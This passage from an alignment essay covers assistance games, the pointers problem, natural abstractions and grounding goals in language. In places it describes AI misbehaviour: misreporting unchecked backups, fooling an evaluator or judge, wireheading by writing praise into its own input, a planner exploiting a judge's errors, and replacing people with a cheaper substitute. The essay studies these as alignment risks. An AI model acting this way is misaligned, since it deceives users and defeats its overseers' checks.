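Steiner, who argued that accurate prediction favours models below the level of people and desires, has a more basic objection to assistance games. Their designers assume that an agent produces the input the assistant learns from, and they fix the model of that agent in advance. But the entire universe determines the input. The keystrokes that arrive depend on the user, a cat on the keyboard, autocorrect, a sticky key and the email that interrupted her. If the assistant can model only a small part of all this, there is no guarantee that the part it models will correspond to a human.

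When the cat produces 2% of the answers to "Delete old files?", gibberish arrives about 40% as often as "n". A noisily rational model with β = 1 treats all the answers as one agent's choices. If gibberish counts as a single option, the model assigns it a utility only 0.9 lower than that of "n". The assistant would then try to serve preferences inferred from the woman's and the cat's typing combined.

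A designer can add a second source of input to the model, and that would probably be enough for a cat. Steiner worries about assistants capable enough to model much more than the human. He wants such an assistant to explain the channel in terms of human-sized agents who live in the world, and to use the same description when it cooperates with them. The mathematics of the game doesn't supply this description, because it starts with a player called "the human" and someone still has to connect that player to the woman at the desk.

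### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of the video game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten types of block, including air. Only the human sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores +1, and each incorrect one scores −1.

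A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict both the blueprint and the human's next action, and searches possible sequences of moves, much as chess programs do.

The AI also needs a simulated human to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, with an experienced player assisting in half the sessions, and compared several models of human players with the recordings.

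| Simulated human | Loss when predicting people building alone (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planner trained to maximise reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisily rational model predicted people worst and built much faster than they did. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. A combination of the two, piKL, came close to people on both measures and seemed to produce the best assistants. The two models based only on reward produced the worst assistants. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on noisy rationality alone, even in a game where everyone knows exactly what the person is trying to build.

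AssistanceZero, paired with the piKL model, built about 26% of the house and reduced the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the expert helper built about 3% and hardly reduced the simulated human's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people build the same house alone and with each of three assistants. The participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on a five-point scale, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and a human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

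The assistant picked out one goal from an enormous number well enough to help real people, but its designers had already decided what form a goal could take. Every θ was a grid of blocks, the reward counted the blocks that differed from it, and the game's software identified which actions were the human's. The players' wants came from the blueprint they were told to build. A player might also have wanted to build the roof herself or change the design halfway through, and no grid of blocks could represent either wish.

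The designers also knew the blueprint in every training session, so they could score the network's guess against it and correct the network. A designer with a record of keystrokes cannot correct a network this way, because nobody has written down what the user wanted when she typed each line.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chat assistants by replacing the blueprint with written descriptions of tasks people might want done. One language model would play a user with a given task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests the code has to pass, some of them hidden from the user, so the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the user wouldn't notice. For other tasks, the judge would have to understand an instruction such as "clear out the old drafts" as the person who wrote it does.

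## Finding what the wants refer to in the AI's own world model

In the Minecraft experiment, every goal was a grid of blocks, and the game's software already defined what a block was. A real user wants things that exist in her own picture of the world. Even if the file assistant had perfectly learned her utility function, the rule for how much she values each outcome, it would still have to work out what the things in that rule are.

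### The right rule with missing inputs

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, sets out the difficulty for an ideal person who has no biases and reasons perfectly from what she observes. Her world model M contains latent variables Z, such as trees, cars and other people's moods, and her utility u is a function of those variables. She chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(Z) | a, d, M],

where d is everything she has observed, and E is an average over the possible values of Z, weighted by how probable her model makes them.

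Her utility depends on Z, not on d. She wants her colleague's comments to be safe, not just to believe that they are. Suppose safe comments are worth 1 to her and lost comments 0, and she is 95% sure that she has copied them into another file. She then estimates her utility at 0.95, but the true value is 1 or 0, and she may never find out which. If the assistant tells her "all comments are backed up" without checking, it may raise her estimate to 0.99, but the true value won't change.

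People can also value things they never think about, such as the happiness of someone they will never meet. They only need to work out the parts of their model that a decision affects. (This is one more reason why behaviour doesn't reveal values, since a person's choices carry no information about things her choices can't influence.)

Wentworth describes what could happen if an AI optimized for the estimate. The AI shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that the news ignores. Nothing in the pictures shows it, so she ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. The pictures from other worlds include news photographs of mass graves, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI concludes that she wants mass killings to stay out of the news. She could rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures,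 but this works only if she can foresee their consequences. A premodern thinker's model of the world might not have included genetic engineering, let alone its effects.

So the AI should serve the true value. But someone might want ghosts to be happy, and not be satisfied with just believing they are. If there are no ghosts, it's unclear what the AI should do, because her utility function may only make sense inside her own model.

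A similar problem could arise if the user of the file assistant makes an ordinary request, such as to keep the original of the March draft, the one her colleague worked on. The assistant then moves the folder to a new disk by writing the same data there and erasing the old data. Its model contains two identical sets of data and when the system wrote each, but nothing in the model determines whether the original survived.

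Wentworth describes a dilemma over which model the AI should plan with. If it uses the human's model, in which a file is an object in one place, it will predict badly. It might delete the draft from her laptop to save space and, because the folder is shared, delete it for her colleague too. If it uses its own model, it will predict well, but one of the inputs to her utility function may be undefined. The designers can improve the AI's model through better engineering, but they can't choose hers.

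The pointers problem is to identify which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, if any do. Solving it also requires defining "correspond" precisely enough to give an AI a goal. Wentworth thought the problem was the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He also thought some latent variables clearly do correspond to something, because even an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree tells you about other trees.

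### Depression and the ghosts of ancestors

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) separates several problems that the alignment researcher Abram Demski thought readers were confusing. One is that people can't evaluate options well enough for their verdicts to be a safe target, which is part of what goes wrong with the mass graves. A second is that people's behaviour is compatible with many different values. A third is that an AI still unsure about their values may have a reason to manipulate them. Demski takes Wentworth's main subject to be a fourth problem, which he calls ontology mismatch. An AI could have a person's exact values and still not know how to act on them, because those values are defined in terms of objects that aren't in its own model.

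The ghost example had confused people, since it seems fine to stop worrying about ghosts if there aren't any, so Demski makes it harder to dismiss. In the new version, you and almost everyone you know try to keep the ghosts of your ancestors happy, and that is your justification for being honest, working hard and not murdering your relatives. Then you learn that ghosts don't exist. You might keep the values and drop the explanation. You might drop every value you had justified by ghosts, and be left with physical pleasure and dancing. Or you might try to work out which values you would have come to hold anyway. You wouldn't trust your first reaction, so an AI that correctly predicted it still wouldn't know what you value.

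His more realistic example is depression. Many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, although people talk about it as a single hidden condition. A model of five symptoms with no hidden cause may need ten links, one for each pair, while a model with a hidden cause needs only five, one for each symptom. A mind with limited capacity has good reason to use the simpler model, and it may then come to care about the hidden cause, even though that variable was only a modelling convenience.

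An AI might understand all the links but have no variable for depression. It could probably treat depressed people better than anyone, but if they asked it to get rid of depression, nothing in its model would correspond to that request. It shouldn't settle for convincing them that their depression is gone, and it would do worse if it used their cruder model.

Wentworth suggested translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski considers this close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation, and in that case he would like the AI to fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. He starts from the view of the person who needs help. She might trust a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression to judge how depressed someone is better than she could, even if she can't follow the theory. In the same way, she could accept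 an AI's unfamiliar model if she had good reason to believe that its estimates track the thing she cares about. Demski doesn't want the target to be her own estimate, because the AI could then reach it by fooling her.

I find this more promising than pure translation because it gives the person a say in what counts as a better model. The user could learn how her disk stores files and decide that any copy that contains her colleague's comments will do. But this depends on her judging well whom to trust, and a new AI has no patients or colleagues to vouch for it.

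### Why a tag on the human isn't enough

A designer might hope that the mismatch affects only a few words, such as "wants". The assistant could then use its own best model for everything else and treat the user as a special object with desires.

Steiner argues that this fails even for someone who wants to eat a strawberry. When people think about her wish, they think of a strawberry as something a person can pick, buy or bite into, and of eating as something a person does for pleasure or out of hunger. They don't describe her in terms of desires and the strawberry in terms of biochemistry. Steiner compares this to the psychologist James J. Gibson's idea of affordances, the possibilities for action that a thing offers. Most people see a door as something to open or lock, while an experienced thief may see ways to get past it.

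An assistant with a tag on the human and a physical model of everything else would have to define "eat" for itself. It might define eating as the arrival of strawberry tissue in the stomach, and a feeding tube would satisfy that definition. A rule against feeding tubes would exclude only that case. Steiner concludes that the AI needs a model of the whole world in terms of what it offers the human, and that this model will have to draw on information from humans about humans, because training for prediction alone wouldn't single out such a model.

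His argument works against a design with one special entry. It has less force against an AI that already describes strawberries, meals and drafts much as people do, because most of the wish then has something to refer to in its world model. Whether an AI would describe them this way depends partly on how learning works, and the designers also need a way to check that it does.

### How well a variable tracks the world

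Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, treats grounding as an empirical question and a matter of degree. An agent's variable is grounded as a feature of the world if someone could use it as evidence about that feature across a wide range of environments. He asks what an agent's symbols are grounded as, and in what contexts, instead of whether they are grounded.

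A thermometer and a meteorologist will usually agree about the temperature of a room. If you put the thermometer in a fridge in the corner, its reading no longer matches the room's temperature. A motivated meteorologist would notice and move it, or find another way to measure. Armstrong counts her estimate as well grounded because it stays accurate when conditions interfere. He adds that she still understands temperature on a day when she can't be bothered to check and guesses badly, so her model of temperature matters more than any particular report.

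His formal condition for perfect grounding involves an observer who watches the agent. Let f be the observer's own variable, f* the observer's estimate of the agent's variable, and h everything the observer has experienced. In simplified notation, grounding is perfect if, for every possible h and every value n,

Q(f* = n | h) = Q(f = n | h),

where Q is the probability the observer assigns. Armstrong considers this far too strict for real cases, since it means that the observer always defers to the agent. If the variable is the number of people in a room, you should trust the agent's count when it is in the room and you aren't, and usually not when you have swapped places. A convincing humanlike robot in poor light might mislead either of you.

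The designers can use the relations between patterns to find candidates for a variable. In one of Armstrong's examples, "gavagai" might mean either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and "snark" probably means "fur". If snark nearly always accompanies gavagai, "gavagai" probably means "rabbit". If it almost never does, "cooked meal" is more likely.

Suppose the file assistant's designers have found two patterns that might mean "the user is satisfied". One tracks the messages she sends, and the other tracks the state of her files. For a large number of past jobs, the designers went through the folder with her the next day to find out whether she was really satisfied. The figures are invented.

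| Conditions | Share of jobs | Message pattern is right | File pattern is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| A colleague is typing on her keyboard | 1% | 55% | 90% |
| The summary leaves out a deleted file she wanted | 1% | 20% | 85% |

Over the whole record, each pattern is right about 95% of the time, and the message pattern is slightly better on an ordinary day. Only the unusual jobs show that the message pattern refers to something other than her satisfaction. An assistant with that pattern as its goal would have a reason to make those jobs common. If half of its summaries left out a deletion and the rest of its jobs were ordinary, the message pattern would be right 58% of the time and the file pattern 90%.

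Armstrong's account has the advantage of making this testable, but the designers can test only the conditions they think of. The tests also give only limited evidence of how the assistant thinks. In another of his examples, an agent feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold. An observer could use the combination to tell when it is cold, even though the agent has no variable for cold. The designers could likewise find a combination of patterns that tracks the user's satisfaction very well but plays no part in how the assistant thinks about her.

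Developers might prefer to ask the assistant directly whether the user is satisfied, and train it to answer correctly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on this approach. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can reward answers about it only for matching their own best guess, not for being correct.

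If those guesses contain mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, an AI that scores as well as possible in all conditions will repeat them, much as a model of the user's approvals could learn her predictable errors. If the guesses are perfect during training but would be wrong elsewhere, the AI may turn out honest or may have learned to simulate the developers, and no one can tell which from its behaviour in training. The second result shows only that honesty isn't certain, and it assumes a training method that doesn't favour any of the equally successful AIs over the others. Real training methods do favour some, and they might favour honest ones. But Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables. They say that this leaves out ontology mismatch, and they ask what an honest answer would be if the question were about something that isn't in the AI's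 model.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Armstrong imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, the undeciphered script of the Minoans, together with a much shorter text in both Linear A and English. The short text makes it possible to decipher the whole encyclopaedia, because the Minoan author and the English reader both have concepts that fit the same world. If the encyclopaedia were random symbols, a key that made it informative would have to contain nearly all the information itself.

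The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that a short key exists between people's concepts and an AI's. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that many kinds of mind in our world will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts. The second is that people mostly use those concepts, and the third is that the concepts summarise the information about a thing that matters far away from it.

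A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but to predict what it will do across the room, you need only six numbers for its position and orientation and a few more for the lid. The exact motion of its molecules gets lost in noise. Wentworth's telephone theorem applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only what is near them. If we divide the space around an object into layers, the object's influence has to pass through each layer to reach the next. According to the theorem, the only information that survives over a long enough distance is information that passes from layer to layer almost perfectly.

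He also argues that babies must already have a short list of things a word could plausibly mean, because they can learn "apple" from one or two examples. If an image consists of a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images, and a learner with no prior idea of what an apple might be would need about that many labelled examples to learn which ones show apples. If an AI had much the same list as a baby, its designers could point to a concept with a few examples, as a parent does.

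### When a translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one mind can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. Two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each one's latent variable has to account for everything that connects the two parts, so that once you know its value, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation:

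P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ),

where Λ is the latent variable. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies a second condition, redundancy. This means that either part alone is enough to work out its value, with at most a small uncertainty ε remaining:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it in any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, learning about the molecules in one chunk gives you no further information about the molecules in a distant one.

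If Alice's variable is natural, then Bob's variable determines it, whichever variable he uses. This is because anything that can be worked out from either part alone is shared by both, and Bob's variable has to contain everything they share. The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's only if she can work it out from X₁ alone, and the same argument applies to X₂.

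The theorem still holds approximately when there are small errors. Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. She will nearly always get the same answer unless the coin is almost fair. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her first answer. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines that answer to within about 0.12 bits.

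If X₁ and X₂ are two separate weeks of the user's typing, the language she writes in comes close to meeting the redundancy condition for a natural latent, because either week is enough to identify it. Her wish to keep the March draft fails that condition if she never mentions the draft in one of the weeks. An assistant that was 80% sure she wants it kept would still have 0.72 bits of uncertainty after seeing that week, the same as before. Broader wants may come closer to meeting the condition over longer periods. For example, two separate years of her behaviour might each show that she respects her colleagues' work. Wentworth and Lorell recommend large chunks for a similar reason, since 500 rolls of a loaded die reveal its bias much better than one.

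A want that isn't natural in this sense may still translate, but it isn't guaranteed to translate into every model Bob might have. Even when translation is guaranteed, the theorem doesn't show where in Bob's model to look. Bob's variable might determine Alice's in a very complicated way, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the two would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. In the interview, Wentworth says that a system could perform perfectly by encrypting its input, working on what looks like noise, and decrypting the result. He expects training to favour something more robust, but the theorem doesn't show this.

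### Do networks settle on the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think the evidence for convergence is already ample. They cite human language, 2023 research that found apparent human concepts inside language models, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, which suggested that different modern networks largely converge on common representations. They also cite the success of merging, in which developers combine the connections of several networks into one. Merging is weaker evidence, because developers often merge models fine-tuned from the same original network, so the models may have inherited their similarity.

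*Representing Beauty* (2025), an essay on aesthetics, reviews evidence of this kind to support a stronger claim, that there is one best way to arrange concepts whatever form they come in. Models trained on separate datasets, and on different kinds of data such as images and text, reportedly become more alike as they do better on benchmarks, which shared training data would not easily explain. The essay adds that artificial networks and human brains also converge on similar arrangements. This evidence is second-hand, and the essay uses it to defend a philosophical thesis. Similarity to brain activity also did little to settle what Centaur was computing.

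Networks also may not store concepts cleanly. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a network's internal activity. Ideally, the direction for "red" would be the same for squares and circles, so a detector trained only on squares would also work on circles. *How are linear representations learned* (2026) studies mathematically how networks come to separate two such concepts, shape and colour. It notes that in realistic settings, networks seldom reach the ideal that simple theories predict, and that the separation can get worse during training before it gets better. The paper doesn't address whether different networks represent concepts the same way, but it gives the designers a reason to test a detector for "she wants this kept" on photographs if they built it using drafts.

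I think the evidence makes it fairly likely that a capable AI will have concepts close to "file", "comment" and "colleague". The evidence is much weaker for a concept close to "what she wants". Two networks can arrange most of their concepts in similar ways and still differ on a few, and we couldn't tell which ones from a high average similarity.

### Too many concepts, and lazy learners

In his series *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, Steiner raises two objections to relying on natural abstractions. One is that there may be too many of them. People have several ways of talking about one another, and *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* argues that these produce more than one concept called "human values". If any of these concepts is natural, it seems just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they may even blend into one another.

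For the file assistant, the candidates might include what the user says she wants, what she habitually does, and what she would endorse on reflection. These can have different implications for the March draft. Suppose that eight of the assistant's million or so patterns are natural candidates for her wants. Picking one pattern takes 20 bits, of which the structure of the world supplies 17 and the designers have to supply the other 3. Steiner accepts that the world would supply most of the information. But the last 3 bits could determine whether the assistant deletes a file because she usually deletes files like it.

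*Reply To: "Take 4"* tentatively proposes that some abstractions are more natural than others, because more of the methods that can learn our world efficiently favour them. This could shorten the list of candidates. But the most natural candidate might be her habits, since they are easiest to learn from her behaviour, and she may have meant something else.

The other objection, in *Take 5*, is that learners are lazy. Once a network has learned one way to solve a problem, learning a second way doesn't improve its score, so training doesn't push it to do so. The concept it learns may then depend on where it started. An assistant that has learned to keep files that contain comments may never learn that people care about one another's unfinished work, if the comments alone predict what happens in training. Steiner doesn't think laziness is all bad, since it saves effort and may keep a network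 away from strange solutions. He considers using information about humans during training so that the AI learns the concepts humans want it to learn.

He also distinguishes useful concepts from indispensable ones. A network has to learn the indispensable ones, but he suspects that these are concepts like "discrete object" and nothing as specific as human values. A commenter on *Take 5* replied that he meant a category in between, the concepts that systems produced by gradual, local improvement tend to converge on. This makes the hypothesis more modest. It excludes some of the useful concepts that a lazy learner would miss, so it no longer implies that a concept will appear in an AI just because it would be useful.

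*Abstractions are not Natural* makes a different objection, that concepts depend on the senses. A system that can't detect colour won't form the concept "blue", and for any concept, someone could probably build a system whose sensors prevent it from forming that concept. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is consistent with this, because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree about what they observe. The file assistant observes data and keystrokes, but it has never seen the user's face when she opens the wrong version.

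### If translation fails altogether

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, has argued that an AI's thoughts will probably be too alien to translate well into human thinking, even if people could read them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth calls this the main source of their disagreement and puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about it at 10–20%.

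Wentworth describes an extreme version, in which a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the AI. Such an AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what they mean. If it cared about keeping "humans" around, it would use its own conception of humans and might replace people with something that met its definition but used fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside it would find, at best, rough correlations that break down in new conditions. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe is a reasonable estimate if natural abstraction fails. In milder versions, a translation exists but is long, and the designers would need great precision to get it into the AI.

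Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects an AI's concepts to differ more from human ones when they concern actions, and most when they are what he calls reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", which an AI might lack if it has nothing like effort. He considers human values heavily reflective. Wentworth agrees about many particular values, since people care about their own pain and delight and want some control over their own futures.

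Another commenter expected the AI to form these concepts anyway, since modelling people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. These may include goals that people can't quite explain. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps you predict the mistakes students will make, and knowing what someone is getting at when she struggles to say what she values might similarly help an AI predict her. He thought researchers might be able to find those values in the AI's world model, but he didn't think this would make the AI share them.

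The user's original request, to make the folder easier to navigate, contained a reflective concept. How easy a folder is to navigate depends on how much a person can remember and how long she is willing to scroll. The assistant can search a million files in a moment, so no folder is hard for it to navigate. To help her, it needs a concept of what is difficult for her. If it has only a rough substitute, such as "no more than twenty items per folder", the designers may not notice for a long time, because the substitute will usually give the right answer.

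## Using language to connect words and the world

The file assistant's user asked in English for a folder that is easier to navigate. People have written a lot about what they find easy and difficult, so an AI that learned from their writing might connect "easier" to roughly the concept she had in mind, without anyone searching its world model by hand. The keyboard makes this possible because most keystrokes form sentences. Bacteria, bees and monkeys also send signals, but those signals can't express a request as specific as keeping the draft that a colleague commented on.

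### One representation for words and things

In 2019, Steiner worked out a scheme for using language this way and then published a post-mortem on it. He worried about what he called alien concepts, which arise when an AI matches every training example but represents the examples in a way people wouldn't. For instance, an image classifier might recognise dogs by the texture of their fur and misclassify a hairless dog or a fur rug. Words might help, because they mark distinctions that people make. If training pushed the AI to form a concept for every word, it would form one that picks out dogs, and Steiner hoped this would also work for "human values".

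The scheme uses encoders, which turn data into a list of numbers, and decoders, which turn the list back into data. One encoder and decoder, E_w and D_w, handle what the AI's sensors record about the world. Another pair, E_t and D_t, handle text. The AI can train each pair separately, by encoding a scene or a sentence and trying to recover it from the list. It also sees a smaller number of scenes with English descriptions, and learns to give a scene x and its description t nearly the same list:

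E_w(x) ≈ E_t(t).

The AI can then describe a scene by computing D_t(E_w(x)), or work out what a sentence implies about the world by computing D_w(E_t(t)). Steiner wanted the lists to represent states of the AI's world model, since words attached to raw sensory data would name patches of colour instead of dogs. He kept the rules for predicting text separate from the rules for predicting the world, because sentences follow one another for different reasons than events do.

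To set a goal, the designer encodes an English phrase. Let g be the list for "human values satisfied" and z′ the list for the state of the world after some action. The rule could be that the AI takes the action with the highest expected value of g · z′, a number that grows the further z′ lies in the direction of g. Steiner thought "you did what we wanted" would be a poor phrase, because the AI could satisfy it by changing what people want. He preferred something like "human values as of 2020", with enjoyment, friendship, love and learning added. He hoped the lists would contain enough common sense for a slightly wrong g to do little harm, and he noted that designers might be able to test for this.

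A commenter thought existing linguistic theory could do more, by translating each instruction into a logical formula about events. "Clear out the old drafts" would become, roughly, an order to make it true that there is an event e such that e is a clearing-out, the assistant carries out e, and e removes the old drafts. A program can reason with this formula, but the formula leaves the term "old draft" unexplained, and the commenter left its interpretation to whatever the AI already knows.

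### The keyboard behind the descriptions

Steiner found a weak point in the scenes with descriptions. Somebody typed each description, so the most accurate way to predict one is to model a physical process that ends at a keyboard, including the typist's mistakes.

Steiner had run into the same obstacle a little earlier, in *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (2019). He imagined training an AI to play a game in which it sees some objects and has to find the category people have in mind. You could teach an ancient Roman which animals you mean by "horse" with some gestures and bad Latin, because he already has the concept. The Latin word carries only about a dozen bits, enough to pick out one concept from about 4,000. To teach him "potassium-40", you would have to explain a lot of physics first. The designers want the AI to be like the Roman, with short labels for the concepts people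 find obvious.

However good the labels are, the category that fits the examples best will always be "the things the humans would give as examples". If people sometimes mistake a realistic plastic strawberry for a real one, this category includes some plastic strawberries. Steiner then tried treating the person as a fellow player who is pointing at something, much as in an assistance game. The person's decision to leave out the plastic strawberries they recognise would be a hint that none of them count. But the designers would have to tell the AI that the other player is the human, and not the whole process that produces the examples. That requires referring to a particular thing in the world, which is the skill the game was supposed to teach.

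A commenter on the later post-mortem pointed out that the scheme invites wireheading, since an AI that aims to receive the text "you did what we wanted" has an incentive to take control of whatever supplies the text. The commenter thought that neither adding a separate text predictor on top of the world model nor letting the goal change with the text would remove this incentive.

Steiner agreed that this was serious but thought the unsupervised training would work against it. Suppose the file assistant writes "the folder is perfect, thanks" into its own input. That might satisfy the training on typed descriptions. But the assistant has also learned which patterns language and the world share, from a much larger amount of text and sensory data. By that standard, an assistant has tampered with a keyboard and the March draft is missing.

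He raised a doubt about this reply in the same comment. With unlimited computing power, unsupervised training would also discover that text comes out of a physical channel. He expected the AI to still distinguish a sentence from the situation it describes, but he wasn't sure that this settled the matter. He also wanted to keep the typed descriptions, because unsupervised training alone might find several ways to match language to the world, and the descriptions steer it towards the ordinary one.

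His reply also depends on what the AI compares with g. The scheme calls for comparing g with the state of the world the AI expects, in which case praise in the channel doesn't help the AI. If the AI instead compared g with the text it expects to receive, praise alone would be enough. But the AI learns how to encode a scene partly from typed descriptions, so it may also learn the typists' regular oversights.

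Steiner thought the scheme would help with everyday interpretation, such as turning "Charlie wants to go to the gym" into sensible actions, but he doubted that it would model people the way they want to be modelled. The scheme is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once someone optimises for it. An AI that searches for the highest possible g · z′ will favour strange situations in which nobody has tested what the phrase means. Shah, in his newsletter summary of the scheme, also saw no protection against this. He expected ordinary research to supply the common sense, and thought the hard part would be getting an AI to act on instructions it had interpreted correctly.

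### Asking the model what is good

Ordinary research has since given AI systems a great deal of common sense. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should make people more optimistic about alignment, especially those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. MIRI's researchers had long used stories in which a literal-minded servant ruins a wish. In one by Yudkowsky, you wish for your mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In another, which Nate Soares took from the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room.

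Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values. He was concerned with the separate task of writing down a function that measures how good any outcome is. An AI can understand values without providing such a function, because it might lie or say nothing. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what people intend, so he thought developers would soon be able to show a model an outcome, ask whether it was good, and use the answer. His standard was roughly an ordinary person's judgement, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the outcomes it judges.

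Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human will give a thumbs-up. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which is a separate and harder task than getting it into the AI's predictions. A commenter suggested Barnett's point was that designers can now convey human values in a shorter message, because a line of code can call GPT and ask what's good instead of spelling the values out. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary.

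A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a very short program, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Defenders replied that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and couldn't take in all the context of its decision, whereas a language model inside the AI could share its train of thought. Another critic objected that everyday moral talk is the wrong basis for controlling a powerful AI. This critic said that concepts like corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it, would be more useful but are missing from the training data. Someone pointed out that people do write about corrigibility, so the claim about the training data seems wrong.

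The defenders are right that language has made it much easier to pick out one unlabelled pattern among a million, because a short English phrase can now narrow the choice considerably. *Natural language alignment*, a 2023 proposal, relies heavily on this. It suggests giving a capable model a collection of alignment research and telling it to be aligned in the sense the researchers were trying to describe. The command contains very little information, and the model is supposed to supply the rest from what it has already learned. One supporter commented that researchers can't go on saying they have no idea how to state a goal for an AI when people are already running agents whose goals are written in English. The same supporter expected an AI with the goal of helping humans flourish to decide eventually that some AIs count as human.

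The phone objection has more force when a planner searches for answers the language model will accept. Suppose one part of the file assistant proposes ways to tidy the folder, and a language model judges whether the user would approve. The language model wrongly passes one bad plan in 1,000. A single bad plan therefore has a 0.1% chance of passing. If the planner keeps trying different bad plans until one passes, and the judge's errors are independent, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding within 5,000 attempts. Another commenter on *Natural language alignment* argued that language models aren't very good at navigating the world by themselves, so developers will combine them with other components, which may end up exploiting the language model's errors.

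### Whether capable models have a grounding problem

Armstrong has suggested that language models could supply the normative assumptions that his theorem with Mindermann requires. They have been trained on countless accounts of what people did and why, so they can infer goals from descriptions of behaviour much as a human reader does. He tried this with GPT-3 and considered its judgement imperfect but real. He cautioned that all of this happens in text, so a model could use the phrase "ensure human flourishing" impeccably and still mean something else by "human" and "flourishing".

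A commenter thought the caveat was unnecessary because the statistics of text contain information about the world. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. The commenter argued that a sufficiently capable model would learn this information and have no problem with grounding. Another participant replied that an AI with a perfectly accurate map could still have an incentive to misuse words. If its goal is to "ensure human flourishing", the goal becomes easier to reach when the meaning of "flourishing" shifts towards something easier to achieve. The commenter thought this could happen only if the part of the system that pursues the goal also controls the interpretation. But even if the two parts are separate, the part pursuing the goal has an incentive to fool the interpreter, just as the planner had an incentive to fool the file assistant's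 judge.

Wentworth had a similar argument with readers of his essay on the pointers problem. One of them held that a capable AI would understand English well enough for an English sentence to identify the variables in its world model that correspond to those in a person's. Wentworth answered that he needs the AI to do what he means, not just know it. In his example, training has given an AI the goal of getting him to push a button as often as possible. He offers to push it if the AI designs him a fusion power generator. The AI may understand exactly what he is asking for and still give him a design with side effects he is unlikely to notice until after he has pushed the button.

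The reader agreed about the button but considered it a separate "motivation problem", which arises only after someone has found the right variables. Wentworth didn't accept that English was enough to find them, because the designers would still need a way to point to the right variable before they could train the AI to serve it. A third participant doubted that the AI's variable would be the right one. The AI's concept of a fusion generator might contain only what makes fusion efficient, while a person's includes a building with safety rules.

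A fourth participant pointed out that "the AI understands what I mean" has two senses. It could mean that the AI knows which parts of its own model correspond to the speaker's words, so that the speaker and the AI are referring to the same things. Or it could mean that the AI is very good at predicting how the speaker will react to words, and at choosing words that produce a given reaction. Nobody in the discussion showed that an AI gets the first ability by becoming better at the second.

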